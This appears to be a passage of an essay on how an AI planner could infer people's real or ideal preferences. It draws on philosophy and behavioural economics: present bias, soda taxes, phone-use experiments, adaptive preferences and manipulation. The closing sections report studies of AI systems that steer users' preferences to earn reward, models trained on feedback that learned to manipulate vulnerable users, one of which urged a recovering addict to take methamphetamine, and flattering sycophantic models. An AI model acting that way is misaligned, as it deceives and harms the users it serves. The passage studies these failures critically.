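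In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) argues that records of behaviour are a poor guide to what a person would want on reflection. Someone who watches a video for twelve seconds may like it, may think it a waste of time, or may have looked up because his wife was talking to him. Similarly, seeing a man light a cigarette does not show whether he is enjoying a reward or is ashamed of having bought another packet, a point Brown takes from Sen.

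A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so he can understand them, but doesn't want to take the drug. If a planner recorded only that the doctor wanted to want the drug, it might make the drug cheaper for him. The planner also needs to know which of his desires he wants to act on.

The smoker who wants to quit is the easy case. He knows what smoking does to his lungs, he wishes he didn't need it, and more information would probably strengthen that wish. Brandt's procedure, Railton's adviser and Frankfurt's distinction all support helping him quit.

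A man might be attracted to men and wish he weren't, only because his family taught him to be ashamed of it. Like the smoker, he has a first-order desire and a second-order desire to be rid of it. A planner that always sided with second-order desires would subsidise courses that promised to change him. Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) objects to Frankfurt that a second-order desire is one more desire, and that being about another desire doesn't give it authority.

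Full information separates the two cases better than Frankfurt's distinction does. The smoker's wish rests on facts about his health, while the other man's rests on other people's disapproval, which Brandt's procedure is designed to exclude. The second wish might fade if the man got to know men who lived openly and happily, but shame learned in childhood can survive any number of facts. If the shame survived Brandt's procedure, Brandt's definition would count the wish as rational. An adviser might even tell the man to hide his attraction because his family would disown him. That would be sound advice for dealing with a hostile family, but it wouldn't show that he would be better off without the desire.

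A planner could ask each man whether he would still want to change if nobody else minded. The smoker would probably say yes. The other man might say no, in which case the planner should leave his desire alone. If he says yes, the planner learns less, because he may have absorbed his family's view so fully that he would hold it even if they didn't.

### Recommending what people ideally want

One experiment has tested what happens when a computer system serves the preferences people would like to have. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers then used the answers to train a program to predict both scores for 10 of the articles from a person's responses to the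 other 42.

They then recruited 6,488 new people. Each received the article that the program predicted they would actually most want to read, the one it predicted they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. The two predictions often favoured the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom they differed. Recommendations based on ideal preferences were more likely to be personal finance tips, for example, while those based on actual preferences were more likely to be about a paternity scandal. Everybody read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it.

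| Response | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The figures in every row but the first are averages on a seven-point scale. People who received the ideal recommendation also said they would pay about 19 per cent more for the service. The articles people enjoyed more and chose more often were not the ones they thought did them good. A hedonist might still prefer the article about the paternity scandal, since people enjoyed it more.

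People's reports of feeling better off are not fully independent of their stated ideal preferences. Someone who says she would ideally read about pensions has already judged that reading about them is good for her, and she is likely to repeat that judgement after reading the article. Khambatta and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's finances improved, and they measured only hypothetical willingness to pay. They also counted what people said they would like to want as their ideal preferences, without giving them the extra facts that Brandt or Railton would have given them. Some people may have named serious articles because they were embarrassed to like gossip, which would make them more like the man with the disapproving family than like the smoker.

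*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people choose the values used to rank a whole feed of posts. The platform had ranked their existing feeds by engagement, and those feeds gave prominence to values centred on the individual. Ranking the posts by their chosen values produced an order that was uncorrelated with the old one. A planner with a complete record of what these people had seen and clicked could therefore have inferred little about how they wanted their feeds to look without asking them.

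## Impulse, habit and choices across time

At breakfast Ana plans to cook, and in the evening she orders pizza. Economists who see this pattern often suspect present bias, the pull of whatever is immediate. David Laibson gave the idea its usual form in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). On day t, a person with present bias chooses as if to maximise

uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

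Here uₜ is how good day t is for the person. The ordinary discount factor δ reduces the weight by the same proportion for each further day. The number β further reduces the weight of all days after today, by the same proportion for each. A person with β = 1 has no present bias, and a smaller β means a stronger bias.

Suppose a snack gives Ana 10 units of pleasure now and does 12 units of harm to her health later. Let δ be 1 and β be 0.7. With the snack in front of her, she compares 10 with 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 and eats it. The day before, both the pleasure and the harm were in the future, so she weighted each by 0.7, compared 7 with 8.4, and hoped she would not eat it.

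If her view from the day before is right, the snack makes her worse off by 2. At the moment of eating, she neglects 30 per cent of the cost, or 3.6 units. Economists call this neglected cost an internality, by analogy with an externality, because it falls on the person who makes the choice. A planner can correct it with a charge worth 3.6. Ana then compares 10 with 8.4 + 3.6 = 12, as she would without present bias, and does not eat the snack.

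The right charge still lets her snack when the benefit outweighs the harm. On a day when the snack would give her 13 units, for example, she pays the 3.6 and eats it. But if the planner wrongly estimates that β is 0.5, it charges 6. She then compares 13 with 14.4 and skips a snack that would have done her good.

| Weight the planner assumes | Charge | Ana eats if the snack is worth more than | Resulting mistakes |
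|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 9.6 | She eats snacks worth 9.6 to 12 |
| 0.7 (correct) | 3.6 | 12 | None |
| 0.5 | 6 | 14.4 | She misses snacks worth 12 to 14.4 |

The timing of the charge matters too. If it appears on next month's bill, Ana gives it a weight of 0.7, as she does with any other later cost, so 3.6 feels like about 2.5.

One change of plan is not enough to estimate β. Ana may not have known at breakfast how tired she would be, in which case her evening order reflects new information rather than present bias. The planner could check which way her plans change. If she is only responding to new information, she should sometimes plan a pizza and end up cooking. If she always switches to the easier supper, present bias is more likely, though she may instead be underestimating her tiredness every morning.

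### A tax on sugary drinks

Taxes on sugary drinks are a real policy of this kind. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2018), in *Should We Tax Soda?*, argue that the best tax depends on both the costs drinkers impose on the health system and the harm they do to themselves. Measuring that harm requires an estimate of how much people would drink if they made no mistakes.

That estimate comes from *Regressive Sin Taxes* (2019), in which the same economists combined household purchase records with a survey of nutrition knowledge and self-control. They predicted that American households would buy 31 to 37 per cent fewer sugary drinks if they knew as much about nutrition as dietitians and had no self-control problems. To express this gap in money, they estimated the price rise that would cut purchases by the same amount. If that rise were one cent per ounce, for example, the average drinker would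 be neglecting about one cent's worth of harm per ounce. Their estimates implied that the best nationwide tax would be between 1 and 2.1 cents per ounce. The most common rate among American cities that tax these drinks is one cent per ounce, which Allcott and colleagues think may be too low.

Tastes may also differ, as in any comparison with better-informed people. The economists adjusted for reported tastes, but such reports are imperfect. The survey also measured self-control by asking people whether they drank sugary drinks more often than they should. Someone who says yes may have a present bias, or may be content with her own habits but have absorbed a general disapproval of such drinks.

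A single tax also charges everyone for the average mistake. In the snack example, a person with β = 1 already counts the full cost of 12, so a charge of 3.6 makes him give up snacks worth between 12 and 15.6 to him, even though they would leave him better off. An AI planner could set a separate charge for each person, but it would need to estimate each person's β, and errors that cancel out in a national average would give individual shoppers the wrong charge.

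### How much scrolling is lack of self-control

Phones record behaviour in more detail than shops do, and researchers can also ask phone owners how they want to behave. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults between March and July 2020. An app recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The recruitment advertisements did not mention social media or phone use.

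The experiment separated two causes of heavy use. One is habit, meaning that use today increases the desire for use later. The other is temptation, which leads people to use more today than they would have chosen for themselves in advance. In the model behind the experiment, a stock of past use s carries the habit forward:

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

Here xₜ is use in period t, and ρ is the share of the stock that carries over into the next period. If ρ is 0.5, an extra 60 minutes of scrolling adds 30 to the stock one period later and 15 the period after that. The extra term γxₜ represents temptation. It affects the choice at the moment of use, but the person would not have counted it beforehand. Its effect is similar to that of β in Laibson's formula.

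To measure habit, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. These participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it began. To measure temptation, the researchers let a separately chosen 60 per cent of participants set daily limits on their own apps. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override it immediately.

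| Group and period | Change in daily use |
|---|---|
| Bonus, three weeks before it began | Little or none |
| Bonus, while it lasted | −56 minutes (39%) |
| Bonus, first three weeks afterwards | −19 minutes |
| Bonus, next three weeks | −12 minutes |
| Own limits, over 12 weeks | −22 minutes (16%) |

People continued to scroll less after the bonus ended, which is evidence of habit. They had accurately predicted this lasting reduction, yet they did little to cut down in advance, even though doing so would have made the paid weeks easier. Their early response was only 12 per cent of what the model predicts for people who take full account of habit. They seem to have known that scrolling was habit-forming but largely ignored this when choosing how much to scroll.

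Participants' decision to set limits is evidence of temptation. Nobody paid them to do so, but 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. On average, people gave up $4.20 to keep the limit feature for another three weeks. Participants still slightly underestimated the problem. Those with neither the bonus nor the limits used the apps about six minutes a day more than they had predicted, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

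Habit increases the effect of temptation, because each minute spent giving in to it strengthens the habit. Allcott and colleagues estimate that removing temptation would cut use by 48 minutes a day in the long run, or 31 per cent of initial use. That is more than twice the direct effect of the limits, and roughly what would happen if each minute of regular use created a desire for just over half a minute more. *Digital addiction*, a 2026 Brookings policy brief by the same economists, gives the reduction as about one-third, but it relies on the same experiment.

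The volunteers were not typical Americans, and the experiment began early in the pandemic. The surveys also guided people to set limits that matched their stated ideals, which probably made the limits more effective than a button in a menu would be. But the estimate leaves out how one person's use draws in their friends, which would make the effect of temptation larger across a population.

The 31 per cent figure measures how far people's scrolling departs from what they would have chosen in advance, which is how the model defines temptation. A planner can't treat that share of scrolling as harmful on this evidence. Both groups reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone mindlessly, and said that their use was closer to their ideal. The bonus group concentrated better, but its members' happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not clearly change.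 These results could justify a charge to a desire theorist, but a hedonist would want more evidence.

### What demand for commitment proves

The phone limits are commitment devices, arrangements by which people restrict or penalise their own future choices. A person who expects to choose well later has no obvious reason to use one. So if Ana sets the delivery app to lock at six o'clock, a planner might conclude that she knows she is impulsive and wants a charge on pizza.

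In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) tested this inference in an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people. They offered contracts that penalised people for missing a target and gave them no chance of a financial gain. Many people accepted contracts to go more often, and these contracts increased their exercise. But about half of the people who accepted these contracts also accepted contracts to go less often.

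A wish to overcome laziness can't explain both choices. Some people probably misjudged what the contracts were worth to them, and others may have agreed because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Accepting a contract was also only weakly related to separate measures of present bias. When the researchers made some people more aware of their own inconsistency over time, demand for the contracts fell, perhaps because those people realised they would miss the target and lose the money.

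*When Commitment Fails* reports that people can easily lose money on commitments they choose themselves. In a field experiment, people on low incomes could open a savings account that required regular instalments and charged a penalty for missing them. They chose both the instalment plan and the penalty. The accounts greatly increased average savings at the bank, but 55 per cent of the clients defaulted and lost money. The penalties they chose may have been too small to keep them saving but still large enough to hurt them.

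Allcott and colleagues argue that the gym results do not undermine their own. Their participants kept setting limits for 12 weeks, whereas the people at the gym made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. Participants who used the limits most also tended to report more addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. A planner should look for this kind of agreement among several measures before it treats a request for commitment as evidence of impulse.

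Even when the impulse is real, a contract may not be the best remedy. Carrera and colleagues estimate that their contracts left people worse off, and that a subsidy for each gym visit could have raised average exercise by the same amount more efficiently. Someone who misses a visit under the subsidy loses only that visit's payment. This favours a planner that works through small price changes.

### The rational addict

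Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed a different explanation of habits in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). In their model, people know that smoking today will make them want to smoke more tomorrow. Those who smoke have considered a lifetime of smoking, including the cravings and the illness, and judged it better for them than the alternatives. Smokers of this kind create no internality, so a planner should charge them only for harm to others.

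The model predicts that smokers will cut down as soon as they hear that cigarettes will cost more next year, because a weaker habit will save them money. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found such a response in *Is Addiction Rational?* (2001). But they also showed that it doesn't distinguish rational smokers from smokers who plan ahead but have a present bias, because both have a reason to cut down early. Only the smokers with a present bias would benefit from a charge meant to help them.

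Demand for limits is a better test, since a rational addict doesn't want to restrict herself. In the model of phone use, rational addiction is the special case with no temptation and full attention to habit, and the average participant met neither condition. Still, 22 per cent of the people with access to limits didn't set any that restricted them. Some may have been happy with their use and others may have had a problem they didn't recognise, and a planner that saw only their screen time couldn't tell the two groups apart.

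### Why the long view should win

The charge of 3.6 is correct only if Ana's view from the day before is the better guide to her welfare. Laibson's formula gives this assumption some support. On any earlier day, both eating the snack and its later consequences lie in the future, so β applies equally to them and drops out of the comparison. With δ at 1, Ana therefore opposes the snack a day, a week or a year ahead, and favours it only when it is in front of her. Economists can describe the charge as based on her settled opinion rather than a momentary one.

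This agreement comes from the shape of the formula. Psychologists often describe impatience with a smoother curve, in which an event D days away has a weight of 1/(1 + kD). Let k be 0.5, and suppose the harm from the snack arrives one day after the pleasure. Four days ahead, Ana values the pleasure at 10/3 = 3.33 and the harm at 12/3.5 = 3.43, so she is against eating it. Two days ahead, she values them at 10/2 = 5 and 12/2.5 = 4.8, so she is in favour. With this curve, Ana's "long view" depends on how far ahead she is asked, so the planner would have to decide how long before supper to ask her.

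Distance in time can also distort Ana's judgement, partly because she can't feel the evening's tiredness at breakfast. Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan, in *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006), found that people's regrets about indulgence faded with time, while their regrets about missed pleasures grew. Students looking back on a recent holiday wished they had worked more, while those looking back on an older one wished they had enjoyed themselves more. A planner that always taxed immediate pleasures might therefore lead people to live in ways they later regret.

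The planner would do better to ask what the person knew at each time than to trust a view just because it is more distant from the choice. A drinker deciding on his fourth glass may be unable to picture the next morning, but when morning comes he remembers the evening quite well, so his regret is good evidence, particularly after a hundred such mornings. The planner could ask Ana an hour after supper, when she still remembers her tiredness and can feel the effects of the pizza. If she is usually glad that she ordered it, her breakfast plan was probably the mistake.

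### Wanting little because there is little to have

Some people's preferences stay the same all day and still seem a poor guide to their welfare. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person has it because the alternatives are out of reach. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has no present bias and would not want a commitment device.

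Amartya Sen stressed that adaptation can hide severe deprivation. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) he cites a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in Singur near Calcutta. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows. The widows had apparently learned to expect so little that they did not complain, and Sen did not think they were healthier. A planner that used such answers to allocate medicine would have given priority to the widowers.

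Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks at a kiln for less pay than the men and seems to have accepted this as normal. Nussbaum proposes a list of things every person should be able to do and be, whether or not they ask for them. This form of the objective list protects Jayamma by giving less authority to what she says she wants.

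It may also misread her. In *Adaptive Preference* (2007), Harriet Baber argues that women in such cases have often made the best of bad options. If Jayamma doesn't demand equal pay because she expects to lose her job, her silence is evidence about her employer, not her desires. She might take the higher wage immediately if offered it. A planner could find out by making the better option easy and safe to take and seeing whether people take it. The planner needn't judge their preferences defective, but this test can fail with people who have adapted so thoroughly that they refuse.

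Not every adaptation is a loss. A man who goes blind may stop caring about painting and come to love music. If he is as absorbed in concerts as he once was in galleries, it would be strange to discount his happiness because blindness caused the change. Elster contrasts the fox with people who deliberately shape their desires to fit what is possible, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. The blind man may never have decided to change his desires, but that seems to matter less than the fact that he has found something else worth having. The widows of Singur had only stopped asking for treatment they still needed.

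### Experiences that change what a person values

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choosing a change without being able to foresee what it will be like. Her example is an invitation to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love it but can't explain why to a human. A person who has never been a vampire can't know what it is like, and becoming one would also change what she cares about. Paul thinks having a first child can be similar.

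Brandt's and Railton's tests, which depend on what an informed person would want, do not help much here. Before having a child, Ana may be unable to get the relevant information. Afterwards, she would judge with the preferences she had formed as a parent. Parents and childless people may each be glad of whether they had children, judging by the standards of their own lives. A planner that sets the price of nurseries or fertility treatment affects whether Ana has a child, and therefore which preferences she ends up with.

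Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that a person should decide by combining the values of her past, present and future selves:

V = w₁u(past) + w₂u(present) + w₃u(future)

Each u measures how good an option is by the person's standards at that time, and the weights add up to one. Suppose Ana has never wanted a child but would value one highly in ten years if she had one. The last row of the table shows how Ana would judge each life if she were living it.

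| | No child | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Ana at twenty | 4 | 2 |
| Ana now | 6 | 3 |
| Ana in ten years | 6 | 9 |

If only the present counts, not having a child scores higher, 6 to 3. If all three selves count equally, it still scores higher, about 5.3 to 4.7. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, having a child scores higher, 5.8 to 5.6.

Pettigrew does not think that one set of weights is right for everyone. He thinks a person may give more weight to selves closely connected to her present one, but he argues that she owes some weight to earlier selves whose sacrifices she has benefited from. If Ana spent her twenties training as a pianist, she should give that younger self some weight when deciding whether to sell her piano.

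The formula also needs a common scale for the three selves. The 9 in the last row has to mean three times as much as the 3 above it, although Ana never holds both sets of values at once. Parson's weighted sum has the same difficulty with different people. Giving a large weight to future selves also has the odd effect of favouring turning people into whoever is easiest to please, which comes close to manipulation if the planner's own prices cause the change.

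### Whether present preferences about the future are enough

Parson avoids most of these difficulties by having the planner reflect only how people now want to trade the present against the future. This works fairly well for a pension. Ana can say how much comfort she would give up today for comfort at seventy, and the planner doesn't have to know whether she will spend the money on opera or fishing. The rule also prevents the planner from overruling her simply by claiming to know what she will want in thirty years, which nobody could check until then.

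However, the snack is already a problem for the rule, because each of Ana's views about it was her present preference when she held it. Parson also requires correcting for impulse, which favours her earlier view, but he does not specify in his remark about the future which moment to treat as the present.

When a choice can form a habit, the planner has to predict how the choice will change a person's preferences before it can describe the options. An hour of scrolling today makes Ana want more scrolling next month. If the planner leaves that out, it misjudges the hour's full effect on her, as the participants in the phone experiment did. Once someone has forecast the stronger craving, the planner could consult Ana's present preferences about a future that includes it.

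Parson needs the discount rate that voters would set only if each person's own measure of welfare doesn't already account for time correctly. Suppose Ana gives next year 0.9 of the weight of this one, and voters also choose 0.9. If the planner applies both, next year's benefits to her count for only 0.81, which neither she nor the voters asked for.

The rule is least convincing when a person wants to bind a future self who will disagree. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give them to the peasants. He fears that he will become conservative with age, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. His present preference about the future is clear, but in middle age he will have an equally clear present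 preference for keeping the land.

A planner that followed Parson's rule year by year would help the nobleman give his estates away when he was young and try to recover them when he was older. When a choice is easy to reverse, such as what to have for supper, the planner can follow the person's present preferences with little risk and adjust when those preferences change. When a choice is permanent, the planner should also forecast how the person's values are likely to change and show them the forecast before they decide. The young nobleman might still sign the estates away after seeing what became of other radicals with large inheritances.

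## Manipulation of what people want

The nobleman may turn conservative without anybody intending it, but people also change each other's wants on purpose. Parson requires that nobody has manipulated the model of a person's welfare to benefit themselves. He doesn't define manipulation. The planner can't discard every preference that somebody else influenced, because almost nothing would be left. For example, Ana likes soup because her grandmother made it, and she likes pizza partly because of years of advertisements.

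### Three tests for manipulation

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons, and with coercion, which leaves her no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what manipulation itself is, and *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) reviews their proposals at length. Three ideas from that debate matter most for a planner.

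On one account, manipulation is hidden influence. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested in 1981 that a manipulated person doesn't know or understand how somebody is affecting her choice. This covers subliminal messages and tricks that exploit biases, but not nagging, guilt trips or peer pressure, which many people call manipulative even though they are hard to miss. For example, a teenager who nags her parents for a new phone is open about what she wants and how she is trying to get it.

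Manipulation could also be defined as influence that bypasses reasoning. If "bypasses" means that the person's judgement plays no part, the definition covers little besides hypnosis and subliminal advertising, which probably work much less well than people imagine. If it means any influence that isn't a reason, the definition covers far too much. It could include putting a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, from which a smoker may learn nothing new, or wearing a clean shirt to a job interview, which is little evidence of how somebody dresses the rest of the year.

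The last idea is that manipulation serves the influencer at the person's expense. Anne Barnhill's definition includes a weaker version, that the influence is typically or probably not in the person's self-interest. Parson's wording is close to the stronger version. But people can manipulate someone for her own good. Suppose a woman has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and a friend uses a guilt trip to stop her. The friend may be right to do it, but most of us would still call it manipulation and prefer an honest method that worked equally well.

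Four cases show where the tests disagree. A pizza firm runs an advertisement that shows friends laughing round a table and gives no information about the pizza. A candid friend tells Ana that the money she spends on pizza could pay for a holiday. Ana's employer enrols her in a pension unless she opts out. A music teacher exaggerates a pupil's talent to get her into a class that later leads to a career.

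| Case | Hidden? | Bypasses reasoning? | Serves the influencer at her expense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | Partly, since she knows it is an advertisement but may not notice the association | Mostly | Yes, if she would have been better off without the pizza |
| Candid friend | No | No | No |
| Pension default | Often | Mostly | No, unless the employer profits from poor terms |
| Teacher | Yes | Partly, since she reasons from a false belief | No |

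By all three tests, the friend is not manipulative. The tests give different answers for the default and the teacher, the cases closest to what a well-meaning planner would do. If only self-serving influence counted as manipulation, a planner could scare Ana off pizza with invented statistics without manipulating her, because it doesn't profit when she eats vegetables. The self-serving test is still useful for deciding which firms to examine, but the planner needs a stricter rule for its own conduct, such as using only influences that would still work if it explained them to Ana.

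A £3 charge that Ana can see would satisfy that rule. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation doesn't interfere with a person's options but perverts the way she reaches decisions. An open charge does roughly the reverse, because it raises the price of one option and lets her decide in her own way. The same £3 could break the rule if the app displayed it as a "late-night demand fee".

A planner that has to list options in some order still needs to justify the order it chooses. Defenders of defaults often argue that some influence is unavoidable, because every form has a default and every menu has an order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't permit a man to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

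Some philosophers doubt that any definition will cover every case. Shlomo Cohen thinks that influences resemble clear cases of manipulation to different degrees, with no boundary between manipulation and innocent influence. A planner could still avoid the clear cases without such a boundary, but it also has to decide how much weight to give a preference with a mixed history. To do that, it needs to know how the influence affected the preference.

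### Preferences that firms have shaped

John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that producers create many of the wants they satisfy. If a firm makes people want silk shirts and then sells them some, the sales are poor evidence that the shirts made anyone's life better. Hayek replied in 1961 that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that literature is worthless, since people learn to want novels largely because novelists have written some.

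Hayek's reply answers the claim that an induced want is worthless, but it doesn't show that induced wants are good evidence of benefit, which the planner needs. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that an AI system can become very effective at satisfying wants it helped create. A planner that took the resulting purchases as proof of benefit might subsidise the product. Firms would then have a new reason to cultivate demand, since each success would bring both a sale and a more favourable price from the planner.

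How serious this is depends on how well firms can change what people want. Michael Phillips reviewed a large body of evidence in 1997 and concluded that some advertising is manipulative but that critics greatly overestimate its power. A planner could check individual campaigns by comparing people who saw them with similar people who didn't. A campaign that moved Ana from one brand of pizza to another would hardly change the planner's estimate of her welfare, but one that made her dissatisfied with her own cooking would change it more.

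*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) defines the problem formally, starting from the second welfare theorem. According to this classical result, under certain conditions a planner can reach any Pareto optimal outcome by redistributing money and then letting people trade at market prices. This is useful to a planner that works through prices, but the theorem assumes that people's preferences are fixed.

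Perrier represents the process that forms a person's preferences as a function Φ:

Φ(history) = preferences

The history includes everything the person has learned and lived through. A manipulation externality occurs when another party's action replaces Φ with a new function Φ′. This change upsets the planner's arrangement if it alters which affordable options the person prefers to the one planned for her, and nobody has anticipated the change, priced it, compensated for it or governed it by rights. Perrier treats a change as benign if it comes from the person's own legitimate learning or from public information, or if she still can't afford anything she would prefer to the planned option.

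Suppose the planner sets prices and pays Ana a transfer so that the best week she can afford has four home-cooked suppers and three pizzas. After the money arrives, but before she shops, a pizza firm's chatbot teaches her over a few evenings to treat a bad day at work as a reason to order in. Her days at work are no worse than before, but after a bad one she now prefers pizza. She can afford five pizzas and buys them. The prices and the transfer were right for her preferences last week, but they no longer produce the planned outcome.

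Ordinary externalities are easier to handle because they don't change the preferences a planner uses to measure the harm. For example, a planner can ask people what they would pay to keep fertiliser out of a river. But when a firm changes Ana's preferences, it also changes the planner's measure of the damage.

The definition covers actions that disrupt a plan, which aren't always the ones that wrong a person. If the chatbot made Ana desperate for the three pizzas she was going to buy anyway, that would count as benign. A friend privately persuading her to take up cooking could count as an externality if nobody had anticipated it. The exemption for anticipated changes is the most worrying part, because a planner that deliberately reshaped Ana's preferences would have anticipated the result, so the change would not count as an externality.

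### How well AI systems persuade

The evidence on advertising comes mostly from messages that are the same for everybody, but a chatbot can answer each person's objections. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British participants. Extra training for persuasiveness made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27 per cent more so. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

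This is a problem for all three tests. The participants knew they were in a conversation and were given what looked like reasons. Some of those reasons were false, so the participants, much like the music pupil, were judging from bad information. A planner that looked only for hidden or emotional influence would miss this kind of influence.

In a later study, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. A donation is better evidence than a survey answer, but it doesn't show a lasting change in what the donor cares about. People may have given because the system told them something true about a charity, which Perrier's definition might count as learning, or because they found it hard to say no.

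The older reassurance about advertising may not apply to these conversations. If a firm can change people's choices this much in one conversation, a planner should give less weight to purchases made soon afterward as evidence of what they want, at least until it can see whether the preference lasts.

### A planner that makes people easier to satisfy

Even if no firm manipulates anybody, the planner still affects what people come to want, because prices affect what they do and people develop tastes for what they do. A planner that aims to satisfy preferences can therefore raise its score by shifting those preferences toward things that are easy to provide, as well as by satisfying the ones people already have.

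Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model of this. In the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, one fixed reward function scores every action. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, written θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action by the AI system can change both the world and θ. If the system scores each day by the preferences the person holds on that day, it tries to maximise

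R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + … + R(a_T; θ_T)

Here aₜ is the system's action on day t, θₜ is the person's state of mind that day, and R is how good the action is by her standards at the time. This looks like a reasonable aim, since the person who lives through a day seems the best judge of it. According to Carroll and colleagues, training a recommender system to maximise clicks over a long period gives it roughly the same aim.

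For example, a day of books is worth 5 to Ana, and a day of short video clips is worth 3. The system can spend ten days steering her towards clips. Each of those days is worth only 1 to her, but afterwards a day of clips is worth 9. The system compares 100 days of books with ten days of steering followed by 90 days of clips.

| Scored by | Books throughout | Steering, then clips |
|---|---|---|
| The preferences she holds each day | 100 × 5 = 500 | 10 × 1 + 90 × 9 = 820 |
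| Her original preferences | 100 × 5 = 500 | 10 × 1 + 90 × 3 = 280 |

Steering her comes out 320 ahead when each day is judged by her preferences on that day, but 220 behind when every day is judged by the preferences she started with. The system will steer her if it plans far enough ahead and counts her future enjoyment in full, regardless of how her preferences were changed, even if it has no ill will or commercial motive.

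Carroll and colleagues proved a general version for simple cases where the person has two possible sets of preferences and can't go back once she has changed. Suppose a system scores each moment by the preferences she has at that moment. If the best long-run average score after the change is higher than the best available without it, the system will always bring about the change, provided it plans over a long enough period. In Ana's case the averages are 9 with the change and 5 without it.

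The numbers also show why the planner can't tax steering the way it taxes fertiliser. Ana would pay to avoid the change while she still reads books, but would pay to keep it once she watches clips. The size of the charge, and even whether it should be a subsidy, therefore depends on whether the planner asks her before or after the change.

The same numbers also fit a different story. Ana likes pop songs, worth 5 a day to her, and finds opera rather dull, at 3. A teacher gives her ten days of lessons, which she doesn't enjoy much. Afterwards she loves opera, at 9 a day, for the rest of the period. The totals are again 820 and 280, but most people would say the teacher did her a favour. A rule that banned the planner from influencing preferences would protect Ana from the clips, but it would also ban the lessons and much of education.

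Carroll and colleagues make the same point with an example. In one version, an AI system turns a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who is then glad to see more conspiracies. Other stories fit the same mathematics but make the influence look desirable. Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may sometimes be impossible to identify the right objective from the formal structure alone. Somebody has to say how clips and opera differ. The difference might lie in how the lessons worked, in what else Ana lost, or in a view about which pursuits are worth more.

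### Flattery that systems learned from approval

Experimental evidence indicates that training an AI on people's approval can lead it to manipulate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style chats and help with bookings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. In one conversation, a model encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine.

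The models were small by current standards and the users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen with real people. The 2 per cent figure matters most because a planner that checked its effects on the average person, or on a random sample of a few dozen, could easily find nothing wrong. Williams and colleagues also tried continued safety training and using other language models to filter out bad responses. Both helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

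OpenAI ran into a milder form of the problem with real users. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened another signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it in advance seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

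AI flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, can earn a good rating by changing what people believe about themselves, without changing what they want. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. Their experiments had 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own. People who received flattering responses became surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those responses as better, trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again.

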